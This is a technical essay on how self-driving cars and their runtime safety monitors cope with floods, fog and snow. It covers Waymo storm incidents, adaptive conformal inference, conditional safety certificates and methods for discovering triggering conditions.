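Bad weather can also overload remote operators, because many cars need help at once. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and 20 operators, and each request takes five minutes. The operators can handle 240 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car requests help once every ten hours, which produces 50 requests an hour. In a storm, each car requests help ten times in an hour and a half, which produces more than 3,300 requests an hour.

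In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The *San Francisco Chronicle*, quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), reported that 1,600 Waymo cars stalled because they needed an operator's confirmation before crossing intersections with dead traffic lights. Asking for confirmation was a cautious choice for a single car, but hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system and caused a common-cause failure across the fleet.

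### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

Waymo's recall report on flooded roads, dated 6 May and published by NHTSA, describes a car that detected the danger but responded badly. On 20 April, the unoccupied car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected potentially impassable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). Earlier that month, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in San Antonio. Neither incident injured anyone.

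A car has to treat the edge of deep water as an obstacle and stop before it. Slowing down is the right kind of response to fog or a slippery road, but it doesn't make deep water passable. At 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, with a half-second delay, the formula gives a stopping distance of 36 metres if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and 62 metres if it brakes at 3. The recall report doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, so it is unclear how hard the car would have had to brake.

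Waymo says the defect affects "higher speed roadways", where a car may slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane. The software may have given more weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic than to the water, which would be reasonable for a shallow puddle. This is a guess, because Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. These are all the vehicles capable of driverless operation that ran the software before the changes of 20 April, and Waymo estimates that all of them had the defect. Waymo restricted operations on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

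As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions in which a car is more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This in effect narrowed the ODD, so that cars would less often have to decide how to respond to a flooded road. The report doesn't describe any change to what a car does when it detects deep water.

In May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA told the company to describe it in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, letter of 11 May 2026). As of early December, there was no sign of that report. Waymo did change its software in the meantime. It resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio in September (Karlis, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*, 2026). CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026)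 describes better floodwater detection, changes to navigation and faster alerts about heavy rain. These updates may be part of the final remedy, but better detection alone would not have fixed the failure of 20 April.

### A storm without a warning

The interim restrictions depended on knowing where flooding was likely. On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio incident, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the National Weather Service had not yet issued any flash flood alert when the car reached the water. Waymo monitors these alerts to guide its plans, although it says it also uses other weather data.

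In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger says her car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, so a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes. If her account is right, the car first chose a bad place to stop and later probably failed to recognise the water, or its depth.

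AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio's passenger service was already on hold.

### The Bay Area storm of 18 November

In San Francisco, Waymo had more notice. It tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. Several cars had already stalled by the time Waymo announced it in the app, shortly after 11 a.m.

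Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A witness wrote that the blocked lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. The *Chronicle*, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around the car. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists another disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

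Passengers had trouble getting help. One rider told the *Chronicle* that her car stopped on Fell Street and three specialists took half an hour to move it remotely to the right lane. Another rider, quoted by Barmann, could no longer reach support after an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times. He suspected that support was overloaded with calls, as the operators had been during the power cut.

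The Oak Street car stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have. Stopping probably protected the car and anyone in it but shifted some of the risk to other drivers. To respond well, the car also needed to choose where to stop, for example by backing away or turning into a side street before traffic closed in behind it. This is harder when many cars have to do it at once. Kröger and Brettin warn that a roadside may not have enough space for several stopped vehicles from the same fleet.

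Human drivers had trouble too. Barmann reports that at about 10:35 a.m., firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city. A person who drives into deep water can be in far more danger than a passenger in a stalled robotaxi on a passable street. To tell from these incidents which group coped better, we would need to know how many automated and human-driven cars were on the road that morning.

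### Withdrawing the fleet before a storm

The Oak Street car was blocking traffic about 40 minutes before Waymo announced the pause. After a pause is announced, cars still need time to finish their trips and drive to a depot. If that takes an hour, the company has to decide to pause service an hour before the flooding starts.

Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of public safety advisories, unusually high tides and forecasts of a severe atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Waymo set no end date for the pause (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

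Tides are predictable years in advance, and meteorologists can often detect a large storm days before it arrives. It is much harder to predict which street will flood, because flooding depends on details such as a blocked drain, and the rain may fall from a small storm that develops within an hour, as in Atlanta.

A simple rule for deciding when to withdraw compares the cost of a pause, C, with the loss L if flooding catches the fleet on the road. A pause is worthwhile when the probability of flooding, p, satisfies

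pL > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose a one-day pause costs the company $300,000 in lost fares, and stalled cars would cost it $1 million in refunds and repairs. It should pause if the probability that cars will stall is above 30%. But stalled cars also delay ambulances and force other drivers into deeper water. If this harm adds $2 million to the loss, the threshold falls to 10%. A pause also harms other people, such as passengers who can't get home or who drive themselves through the storm. If that harm is valued at another $300,000, the threshold rises to 20%.

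These figures are invented, and the rule assumes a pause prevents the whole loss. They illustrate how a company that considers only its own costs could keep its fleet running too long, which is a reason to let city authorities take part in the decision. Waymo was already in contact with emergency managers on 18 November about when to resume service.

Withdrawing the fleet across a region also stops cars on hills that will never flood, and a company that does this for every forecast of heavy rain will offer an unreliable service in winter. Closing only low-lying streets would preserve more trips, but it requires an accurate map of where water collects and leaves less margin for error in the forecast. Neither measure changes the cars. When AJC asked how a Waymo car would respond to a road flooded by a water main break, which no weather forecast can predict, the company did not answer.

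## What a self-adaptive monitor needs

The right alarm threshold and the right response to bad weather both depend on the conditions. A self-adaptive monitor changes its own thresholds, models or permitted responses as conditions change. This can make it more useful than a fixed monitor, but it adds new ways to fail.

### One threshold for all weather

Suppose a monitor scores perception once a second. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 when perception is reliable and on 4 when it isn't. As in the false-alarm example, perception is unreliable in one second out of 10,000 in clear air and one out of ten in fog.

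| Alarm threshold | False alarms in ten clear hours | Unreliable seconds caught in one foggy hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 224 | 336 of 360 |
| 4.3 | 0.3 | 138 of 360 |

If every alarm stopped the car, the lower threshold of 2.5 would stop it needlessly about every three minutes on a clear day. The higher threshold of 4.3 would miss most of the unreliable seconds in fog. A monitor that uses 4.3 in clear air and 2.5 in fog avoids both problems, provided it can distinguish the two conditions.

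Developers usually set a fixed threshold from labelled recordings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes one threshold that balances missed events against false alarms and another that guarantees catching a chosen share of events. Both thresholds depend on the weather in the recordings, so if 95% of the recordings show clear air, fog has little influence on either threshold.

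*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a monitor that sets a threshold for each scene according to how hard the scene is to classify as safe or unsafe, then corrects the threshold with held-out recordings. The monitor needs no labels while the car is driving, but the correction may be wrong in a kind of snow that the recordings don't contain.

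### The loop, and a snow squall

Engineers often build self-adaptive software as a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) apply this loop to automated machines. They divide the analysis into what the system can currently do safely and how dangerous its situation is. For example, a short detection range reduces capability, while a traffic jam around the next bend increases risk.

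Suppose the car in the motorway example enters a snow squall at 108 km/h.

1. *Monitor.* The car collects lidar echoes from nearby snowflakes, the contrast of lane markings, the distances at which its camera detects mapped road signs, wheel speeds and the air temperature.
2. *Analyse.* From these, the software estimates a detection range of 60 metres, give or take 10, and available braking of 3 metres per second squared.
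3. *Plan.* For the cautious range of 50 metres, the earlier stopping formula gives a limit of 57 km/h. The software selects that speed, gives the radar more weight, lowers the alarm threshold and looks for an exit.
4. *Execute.* The car slows at 2 metres per second squared, which takes about 7 seconds and 160 metres.

The loop then starts again. Its shared knowledge includes the map, each detector's measured range in snow, and limits that no plan may exceed.

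For most of those 160 metres, the car is still going too fast to stop within its detection range. A faster computer would hardly help, because braking takes up most of the time. As with the abrupt fog bank, the car needs a warning before it gets there.

### What may change and what must stay fixed

| May adapt | In the snow squall | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Falls from 4.3 to 2.5 | Never above 4.3 |
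| Sensor weights | Radar counts more, camera less | Only combinations that engineers have tested |
| Speed limit | Falls from 108 to 57 km/h | The car can always stop within its detection range |
| Active model | A detector trained on snow takes over | Only models that engineers tested before release |
| Permitted ODD | Excludes bridges without a shoulder | Never wider than the approved ODD |

The definition of safe behaviour must stay fixed too, along with the emergency braking function and the car's ability to reach a minimal risk condition. If the loop could relax the stopping-distance rule, it could satisfy the rule without making the car safer.

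A car may narrow its own ODD, but people should decide whether to widen it. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that designers and regulators repeatedly revise the permitted combinations of use and context as they learn from tests. For example, they might permit light snow after a winter of trials. A car that widened its own ODD during a storm would skip those trials.

A monitor that learns new rules also needs human review. The fuzzy monitor by Salvi and colleagues can keep learning as labelled data arrive. Once its predictions are accurate enough, the software saves the current version and notifies a person, who reviews that version as possible safety evidence.

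### Requirements for safe adaptation

The loop needs a performance signal that doesn't depend on labels. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes how a project with Level 4 prototypes chose such signals. In the paper's example, safety engineers want to track the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The car can't measure this directly, so the detector's developers may suggest substitutes, such as disagreement within an ensemble, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed.

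Some evidence that the camera missed an object is available only after the miss. If the camera first detects a stationary lorry at 40 metres on a straight, open road, it must have missed the lorry at 60 metres. At 108 km/h, the car covers those 20 metres in less than a second. The evidence may still come too late to avoid this lorry, but the monitor can use it to set the next threshold.

The signal also needs a reference that doesn't fail under the same conditions as the channel it checks. For a camera in fog, that could be the map of road signs or a radar, but not lidar, which fog also degrades.

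The car needs an estimate of current conditions because the right response to a given score can depend on them. In the example above, mistaking fog for clear air would cut the number of unreliable seconds caught from 336 to 138. When the estimate is uncertain, the car should use the foggy threshold and accept more false alarms.

Engineers must verify bounds on every change, including changes made together. Five settings with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and some may be dangerous even if each setting is safe by itself. For example, the loop might permit a higher speed because the radar has a long range, then reduce the radar's weight because slush is covering it, while still permitting that speed. The bounds must also limit the total change, because a threshold that may rise by 1% a minute can be 82% higher after an hour.

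Rapid switching between modes is another danger. Suppose the car enters a slow mode when its detection range falls below 90 metres and leaves it when the range recovers. In drifting snow, the estimate might swing between 85 and 95 metres every few seconds, so the car would repeatedly brake and accelerate in front of other traffic. A simple remedy is to enter the mode below 90 metres but leave it only after the range has stayed above 120 metres for a minute, although the car then drives slowly for a little longer than necessary.

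The car's own response can also cause switching. At half the speed, the camera records twice as many frames per metre, so it tends to detect signs from further away. The monitor could wrongly register this as better weather and let the car speed up again. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* describes a similar problem in automation that adapts to its human operator, where an intervention changes the data that later decisions depend on. A car could reduce this switching by comparing detection ranges only at similar speeds.

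Finally, the monitor must detect when its own performance degrades. Its sensors get dirty, its map goes out of date, and retraining a detector can make its old scores meaningless. The paper on human operators recommends tracking such changes and reducing, in predefined steps, the system's power to adapt. In a car, the monitor might return to its most cautious settings when it fails to detect too many of the signs on its map. It could also run a stored foggy image through its software every few minutes to check that the alarm still works, although this would not reveal a dirty lens.

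### Adaptive conformal inference

One way to adapt a safety margin builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin for the next prediction.

Suppose the monitor predicts how far away the camera will detect the next mapped road sign, and the expected range is 120 metres. In a calibration set of past drives, the camera fell short of the expected range by no more than 20 metres for 90% of signs. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the monitor therefore predicts a range of at least 100 metres. This prediction will be wrong about 10% of the time if new signs are statistically like the old ones, but a snow squall breaks that assumption.

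Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solve part of this problem by changing the allowed error rate after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the current allowed rate and γ is the step size. The value of errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a target and current value of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, one error gives

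0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055.

The monitor now needs a margin that covers 94.5% of past shortfalls. If that margin is 30 metres, the monitor predicts a range of at least 90 metres. Each correct prediction raises the allowed error rate by 0.005, so nine correct predictions cancel one error.

After two more errors in a row, the value falls to −0.035. A negative value makes the margin unlimited, so the monitor can no longer guarantee any detection range. With a sign every 200 metres, the car reaches this point after three late detections, or 600 metres. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the car would reach it after 23 errors, or 4.6 kilometres. A larger step reacts faster but can make the margin swing between too wide and too narrow.

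The method has a long-run guarantee. After T predictions, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. In this example the limit is 19 / T, so the observed rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 1,900 signs, or 380 kilometres. With the smaller step, this takes 3,620 kilometres.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the weather or the detector. Each error lowers the allowed rate by 0.045, and each correct prediction raises it by 0.005. The rate can never go more than one step below 0 or above 1, so over a long drive there must be about nine correct predictions for every error.

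### Errors at the wrong moment

An average error rate doesn't show when the errors happen. A hundred errors in 1,000 predictions meet a 10% target whether they are spread over the whole drive or concentrated in snow.

Easy driving can also leave the monitor slow to react. Suppose the calibration data come from much worse days than today, and the monitor makes 100 correct predictions in a row as a result. The allowed error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so the margin covers only 40% of past shortfalls. If a squall then begins, the monitor could make 14 errors over 2.8 kilometres before the rate becomes negative.

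Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices. It kept the error rate close to 10% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed margin failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But they averaged the error rate over 500 trading days, so a few disastrous days would barely change the average.

The basic method also makes the same correction for every error, whether the camera detects a sign one metre or 60 metres late. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes the severity of each violation in the update, so it controls how severe errors are as well as how often they occur. This suits driving better, but like the basic method, it controls a long-run average.

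Late feedback is another problem. If a monitor makes ten predictions a second and receives each outcome three seconds later, it makes about 30 predictions before its first correction. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that such delays can increase overshoot, because errors from predictions made before a correction keep arriving after it.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version in which every outcome arrives a fixed number of steps late. A delay of ten steps splits the updates into ten separate sequences, each using only every tenth outcome. In the road-sign example, this raises the limit on the long-run deviation from 19 / T to 190 / T.

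They also simulated sudden changes in prediction errors. Longer delays generally caused deeper drops in accuracy, but recovery didn't always take longer. After the largest shift in the average error, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, perhaps because they had selected a larger step size for the longer delay.

A delay matters most when it is long compared with how long conditions last. A three-second delay hardly matters in fog that lasts an hour, but in gusts of snow that last five seconds, it makes much of the feedback out of date. El Halabi and Brandt express this as the ratio of delay to memory, the time over which past errors remain informative. Using this ratio instead of the delay alone reduced the unexplained variation in their results by 79% when errors faded smoothly, but by only 9% when errors jumped at random between two average levels. The errors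 of a car passing through patches of snow may be more like the jumps, in which case the ratio would be a poor guide.

A car could also request feedback, for example by asking a remote worker to label an image. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that have to request outcomes, and handles late answers by running several copies of its algorithm in turn.

### A test on simulated cars

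In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a complete monitor around this method. A small simulated car drove through a hallway using 21 lidar beams. The monitor predicted the car's path for the next five time steps and raised an alarm if the car might come within 30 centimetres of a wall. The researchers then removed five of the beams or added noise to the lidar.

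In the table, "caught" is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and "correct" is the share of its alarms that were right.

| Monitor | Five beams missing: caught | Five beams missing: correct | Noisy lidar: caught | Noisy lidar: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 96% | 61% |
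| Adaptive margin, retrained predictor | 94% | 76% | 98% | 79% |

When lidar beams were missing, the adaptive margin detected no more violations than the fixed one. The large gain came from retraining the path predictor on drives it had predicted badly. With noisy lidar, the adaptive margin detected slightly more violations, but about four in ten of its alarms were false.

Lin and colleagues kept the original predictor alongside the retrained ones and let the software choose among them during the drive. In one example, a retrained predictor did better on the difficult parts of the course but worse on the rest. This is a reason for an adaptive monitor to switch between models rather than replace one with another.

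The test gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform in fog, because the monitor had error-free data on the car's position and the walls. The lidar problems affected only the software that steered the car. The monitor could predict that a badly steered car would come too close to a wall, but it never had to find a wall that its own sensors had missed.

### When bad weather becomes normal

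The main danger of adaptation is that a monitor may stop flagging degraded performance during long bad weather. Suppose it calibrates itself on the latest 250 road signs, which cover 50 kilometres. Fog then cuts the camera's range from 120 to about 45 metres. The monitor's first predictions in the fog are wrong, so it raises alarms. After 50 kilometres of fog, all 250 signs were seen in fog, so the monitor correctly predicts a range of about 45 metres and its error rate returns to 10%.

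A monitor that adapts to fog is useful if the car sets its speed from the predicted range, because the car then drives slowly for as long as the fog lasts. But if the monitor raises an alarm only when performance is unusual, the alarm stops once the monitor has adapted, even though the camera's range is still 45 metres. The monitor should therefore keep the minimum acceptable performance fixed while it adapts its estimate of actual performance.

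Changing the length of the calibration window doesn't solve the problem. A shorter window reflects new conditions sooner but also drops clear-weather data sooner. When El Halabi and Brandt compared windows of 100 and 250 steps, the shorter one recovered faster from a shift in the average error in 24 of 28 settings. When the spread of the errors changed instead, the longer window recovered faster in 27 of 35. In their simulations of long-lasting conditions, predictions could work well until the conditions switched and then fail badly, because the window contained few examples of the new conditions.

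Missing feedback can make the monitor more lenient just when perception is worst. If the detector never finds a parked lorry, software that counts the missing detection as a correct prediction will raise the allowed error rate and shrink the margin in the densest fog. Mapped signs avoid this problem because the map shows where they should be. For other objects, a missing outcome should leave the margin unchanged, and a long stretch without outcomes should make the car drive more cautiously.

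A frozen copy of the clear-weather baseline offers some protection, because comparing the current range with it still reveals a loss of 75 metres however long the fog lasts. A time limit on degraded driving would also help, because the car would have to leave the road at a suitable place instead of continuing for hours with reduced margins.

### Certificates, risk estimates and assurance cases

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, restrict adaptation to options that engineers have approved in advance. Each certificate contains several guarantees with conditions that the system checks as it runs. For the motorway car, one guarantee might permit 108 km/h if the detection range is at least 90 metres and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Another might permit 57 km/h if the range is at least 50 metres and the car can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If the car meets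 neither set of conditions, it has to stop somewhere safe.

According to *WAP* (2021), any run-time analysis with a yes-or-no result can serve as a condition. This makes the certificates easy to check but discards information about uncertainty. For example, a range of 51 metres, give or take 15, passes the 50-metre test. Engineers also have to foresee every option. Schneider and colleagues, who have worked on ConSerts for over ten years, suggest adding probabilities. They illustrate the existing approach with a hay baler that steers a tractor from another manufacturer and controls its speed, up to a maximum that depends on what both machines can guarantee.

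Dynamic risk assessment estimates how much harm a weakness could cause in the current situation. Suppose fog makes a detector find a stationary car too late in 2.4% of approaches. If there is one stationary car every 1,000 kilometres, the detector finds one too late about every 42,000 kilometres. Near a traffic jam, with one every 10 kilometres, this happens about every 420 kilometres. The risk is 100 times higher near the jam, even though the detector is equally good in both cases.

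Schneider and colleagues describe SINADRA, a framework that combines road layout, weather, lighting and the behaviour of other road users in a network of probabilities. Its developers have built a proof of concept and used it in a logistics system. *ReSonAte* (2021) measures during design how hazard rates depend on the state of the system and its surroundings, and combines these measurements with current observations while the system runs. Each calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors that supply the observations. That is fast enough for driving, but the accuracy of the result depends on the hazard rates, which are hard to measure for rare weather.

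An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers usually write it before release. Calinescu, Gerasimou and colleagues (2017) developed a method that updates the case as self-adaptive software changes, and tried it on prototypes for ocean monitoring and online finance. *AC-ROS*, by Cheng, Clark and colleagues, uses the assurance case to direct the adaptation loop. In the snow squall, the case might include the claim that the car can stop within its detection range. When new measurements contradict that claim, the loop has to find a change that makes it true again, such as a lower speed.

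Cheng and colleagues tested their software on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues extend the idea to learned components, aiming to use them only in conditions comparable to those that developers validated. Their prototype is a rover with a camera-based object detector. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) applies related methods to an illustrative radiation inspection at a nuclear site.

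These demonstrations show that software can select certificates, update risk estimates and re-evaluate safety arguments during operation. They provide much weaker evidence that the results would be correct on a snowy motorway. If developers overlooked the effect of slush on the radar, the certificate has no condition for it, the risk model has no hazard rate for it and the assurance case has no claim about it.

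### The case for a fixed monitor

Many engineers would rather have a simple monitor that never changes. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a successful monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for aircraft. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Engineers can test this one manoeuvre thoroughly. An adaptive monitor with 1,024 combinations of settings is much harder to test, especially if the order of changes matters.

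This is a strong objection, but the comparison with aircraft is limited because a map can show mountains but not a car that stopped a minute ago. A fixed monitor that reacts only to detected obstacles would still brake too late for the hidden car in the motorway example. A permanent limit of 57 km/h would avoid that crash but make the car useless on a clear motorway.

Schneider and colleagues propose a compromise in which adaptive layers surround a simple "last layer of defense" that is responsible for safety. The adaptive layers should work well enough that the last one rarely has to act. For fog, the last layer could be the rule that the car must always be able to stop within its measured detection range. The speed limit changes with the weather, but the formula for it stays the same. Engineers then mainly have to verify the range and braking estimates, which is still difficult but much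 easier than verifying every possible adaptation.

This fixed rule might provide most of the safety benefit by itself. The adaptive thresholds, sensor weights and models would then be worth their extra complexity only if they prevented more crashes or let the car complete more trips. The paper on human operators recommends comparing limited adaptation with fixed automation and with deliberately not intervening. A useful trial for cars would test the fixed stopping rule and a fully adaptive monitor in the same snow squalls.

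## Testing the system and its monitors before and after release

Tests cover only the conditions someone thought to include. A trial in snow squalls, for example, gives no evidence about low sun on a wet road. Testing therefore starts with a search for triggering conditions.

### Expert lists, control actions and ontologies

Experts can work through an existing classification of conditions. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, built a database from the lists in ISO 21448 and a British standard. They applied it to a robot vehicle that uses four lidars to brake for a stationary object on a dry road in clear weather. For each condition, they considered which part of the system it would affect and what hazard could result.

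| Condition | Effect | Hazard | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow over 5 mm/h with visibility under 500 m | Lidar range shrinks | Robot brakes too late | Add radar |
| Fog with visibility under 200 m | Lidar detects droplets as objects | Robot brakes for nothing | Improve detection, add other sensors |
| Rain over 7.6 mm/h | Wet asphalt lengthens braking | Robot brakes too late | Detect rain and assume weaker braking |

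The rain entry is easy to check with the RSS rules, which the robot uses to decide when to brake. At 50 km/h, with a one-second response and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the rules require a distance of 40 metres. If the wet road allows braking of only 3 metres per second squared, they require 57 metres.

The fog entry leaves out the hazard that lidar also loses range in fog. A sheet like this can include only the hazards its writers think of. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also added conditions one at a time to make causes easier to identify, so their first round did not cover fog on a wet road.

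Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the vehicle's control actions instead of a list of conditions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how the analysis moves from a loss to a hazard, then to an unsafe control action and a safety constraint. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, performs it in the wrong circumstances, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late.

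In an STPA analysis of the motorway car, the loss is an injury and the hazard is closing in on a car it can no longer avoid. Unsafe control actions include failing to brake within the stopping distance and accelerating towards the set speed because the lane looks empty. Analysts then ask why a fault-free planner would do either, and one reason is that fog has emptied its object list. The resulting constraint could be the rule linking speed to visibility. STPA is good at finding such interactions between working parts, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

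An ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary with logical rules. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) uses one to describe circumstances associated with danger and to find them in traffic data. Software can also use an ontology to remove impossible combinations, such as a foggy night with sun glare, from a test plan, but it can't add a concept that nobody has entered.

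Finding hazards in recorded driving depends less on experts' imagination. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic approach towards safety of the intended functionality*, combines expert analysis with software that automatically reconstructs disengagements from real test drives. Engineers can also search for hazards in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* applies its safety-constraint test to generated layouts to find unknown hazardous scenarios. The framework describes layouts with discrete symbols, which suit narrow passages and hidden objects better than the gradual effect of fog on a sensor.

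### Scenes that a model explains poorly

A method from the car supplier Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern combines expert knowledge with recorded data. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, first presented at a conference in 2021, use a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving the probability of each variable's values for every combination of the variables that point to it. The method has six steps:

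1. Experts draw the network. In the first version, weather affected the road surface and the lighting, which both affected reflections. Three things then influenced whether the lidar detector missed a car: reflections, occlusion (something hides part of the car) and truncation (part of the car is outside the sensor's view).
2. Software fills in the tables by counting. If the training data contain 200 largely hidden cars with the same reflections and truncation, and the detector missed 40 of them, the probability of a miss is 40 / 200 = 0.2.
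3. For each car in the test data, the software looks up the probability that the network gives to what happened. A miss in plain view might have a probability of 0.02.
4. It calculates a p-value, roughly the share of training records with an equal or lower probability. A small p-value marks a surprising outcome.
5. It flags a scene if more than 5% of the cars in it have p-values below 5%. In a scene with 20 cars, two surprising ones are enough.
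6. Experts inspect the flagged scenes. They either attribute a scene to chance or name a condition that the network lacks. They then add the condition, relearn the tables and count the flagged scenes again.

Adee and colleagues tested this with data from a car with four lidars on its roof, recorded mostly on European highways. They randomly assigned 80% of the records to training and 20% to testing. The dataset's size is unclear because the paper gives about 20,000 records in one place but 199,645 highway and 863 urban points in another.

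The software flagged 3.7% of the test scenes on average, which made inspection by hand practical. The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for surprising detection results. They found at least one candidate for a new condition in 33 scenes and none in the other 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. Eight scenes contained labelling errors, which are problems with the data, not the lidar.

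| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed cars | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity, such as parked or moving, affects missed cars | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects missed cars | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
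| Truncation removed | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The discovery is modest, since many engineers could have guessed that dense traffic hides cars. None of the ten candidates was a new kind of weather. The random split also puts similar scenes in both sets, so the results may understate the network's difficulty with conditions that are common in the recordings.

The method searches for surprising events, which are not always dangerous. It may also fail to flag a dangerous event that is unsurprising, such as a missed car in heavy rain when the network has learned that the detector often misses cars in those conditions.

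### From correlation to cause

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) combines the search for new conditions with an earlier method for modelling known ones. For the known conditions, Adee divided the area around the car into 20-by-10-metre patches and gave each its own probabilities. The resulting maps show where the detector tends to miss cars.

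A Bayesian network can represent correlations correctly and still lead engineers to the wrong remedy. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with invented data on weather, brightness and missed objects. Its tables imply that the detector misses 4.8% of objects in bright scenes, compared with 5.5% overall, so brightening every image might seem helpful.

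The detector does better in bright scenes, but these are mostly sunny, and it does better in sunshine at every level of brightness. When Gansch and colleagues added a step that brightens images, the miss rate rose to 5.66%. Shifting images towards medium brightness lowered it to 5.39%. The difference is small, but brightening the images would have made the car less safe, even though the correlation between brightness and better detection was accurate.

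A second invented example shows why testers need to test combinations of conditions. The system was 9.6 times as likely to miss an object in heavy traffic as in light traffic, and 4 times as likely with heavy occlusion as with none. Heavy traffic and heavy occlusion together made it 32 times as likely. Gansch and colleagues have not yet validated the approach with data from a real system.

### Three hundred million kilometres of fog

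None of these methods can show that a list is complete. Adee argues that engineers can never rule out that they are completely unaware of some condition, because cars drive in an open world that keeps changing. A network can fit every recorded scene well and still lack a variable that matters the following winter.

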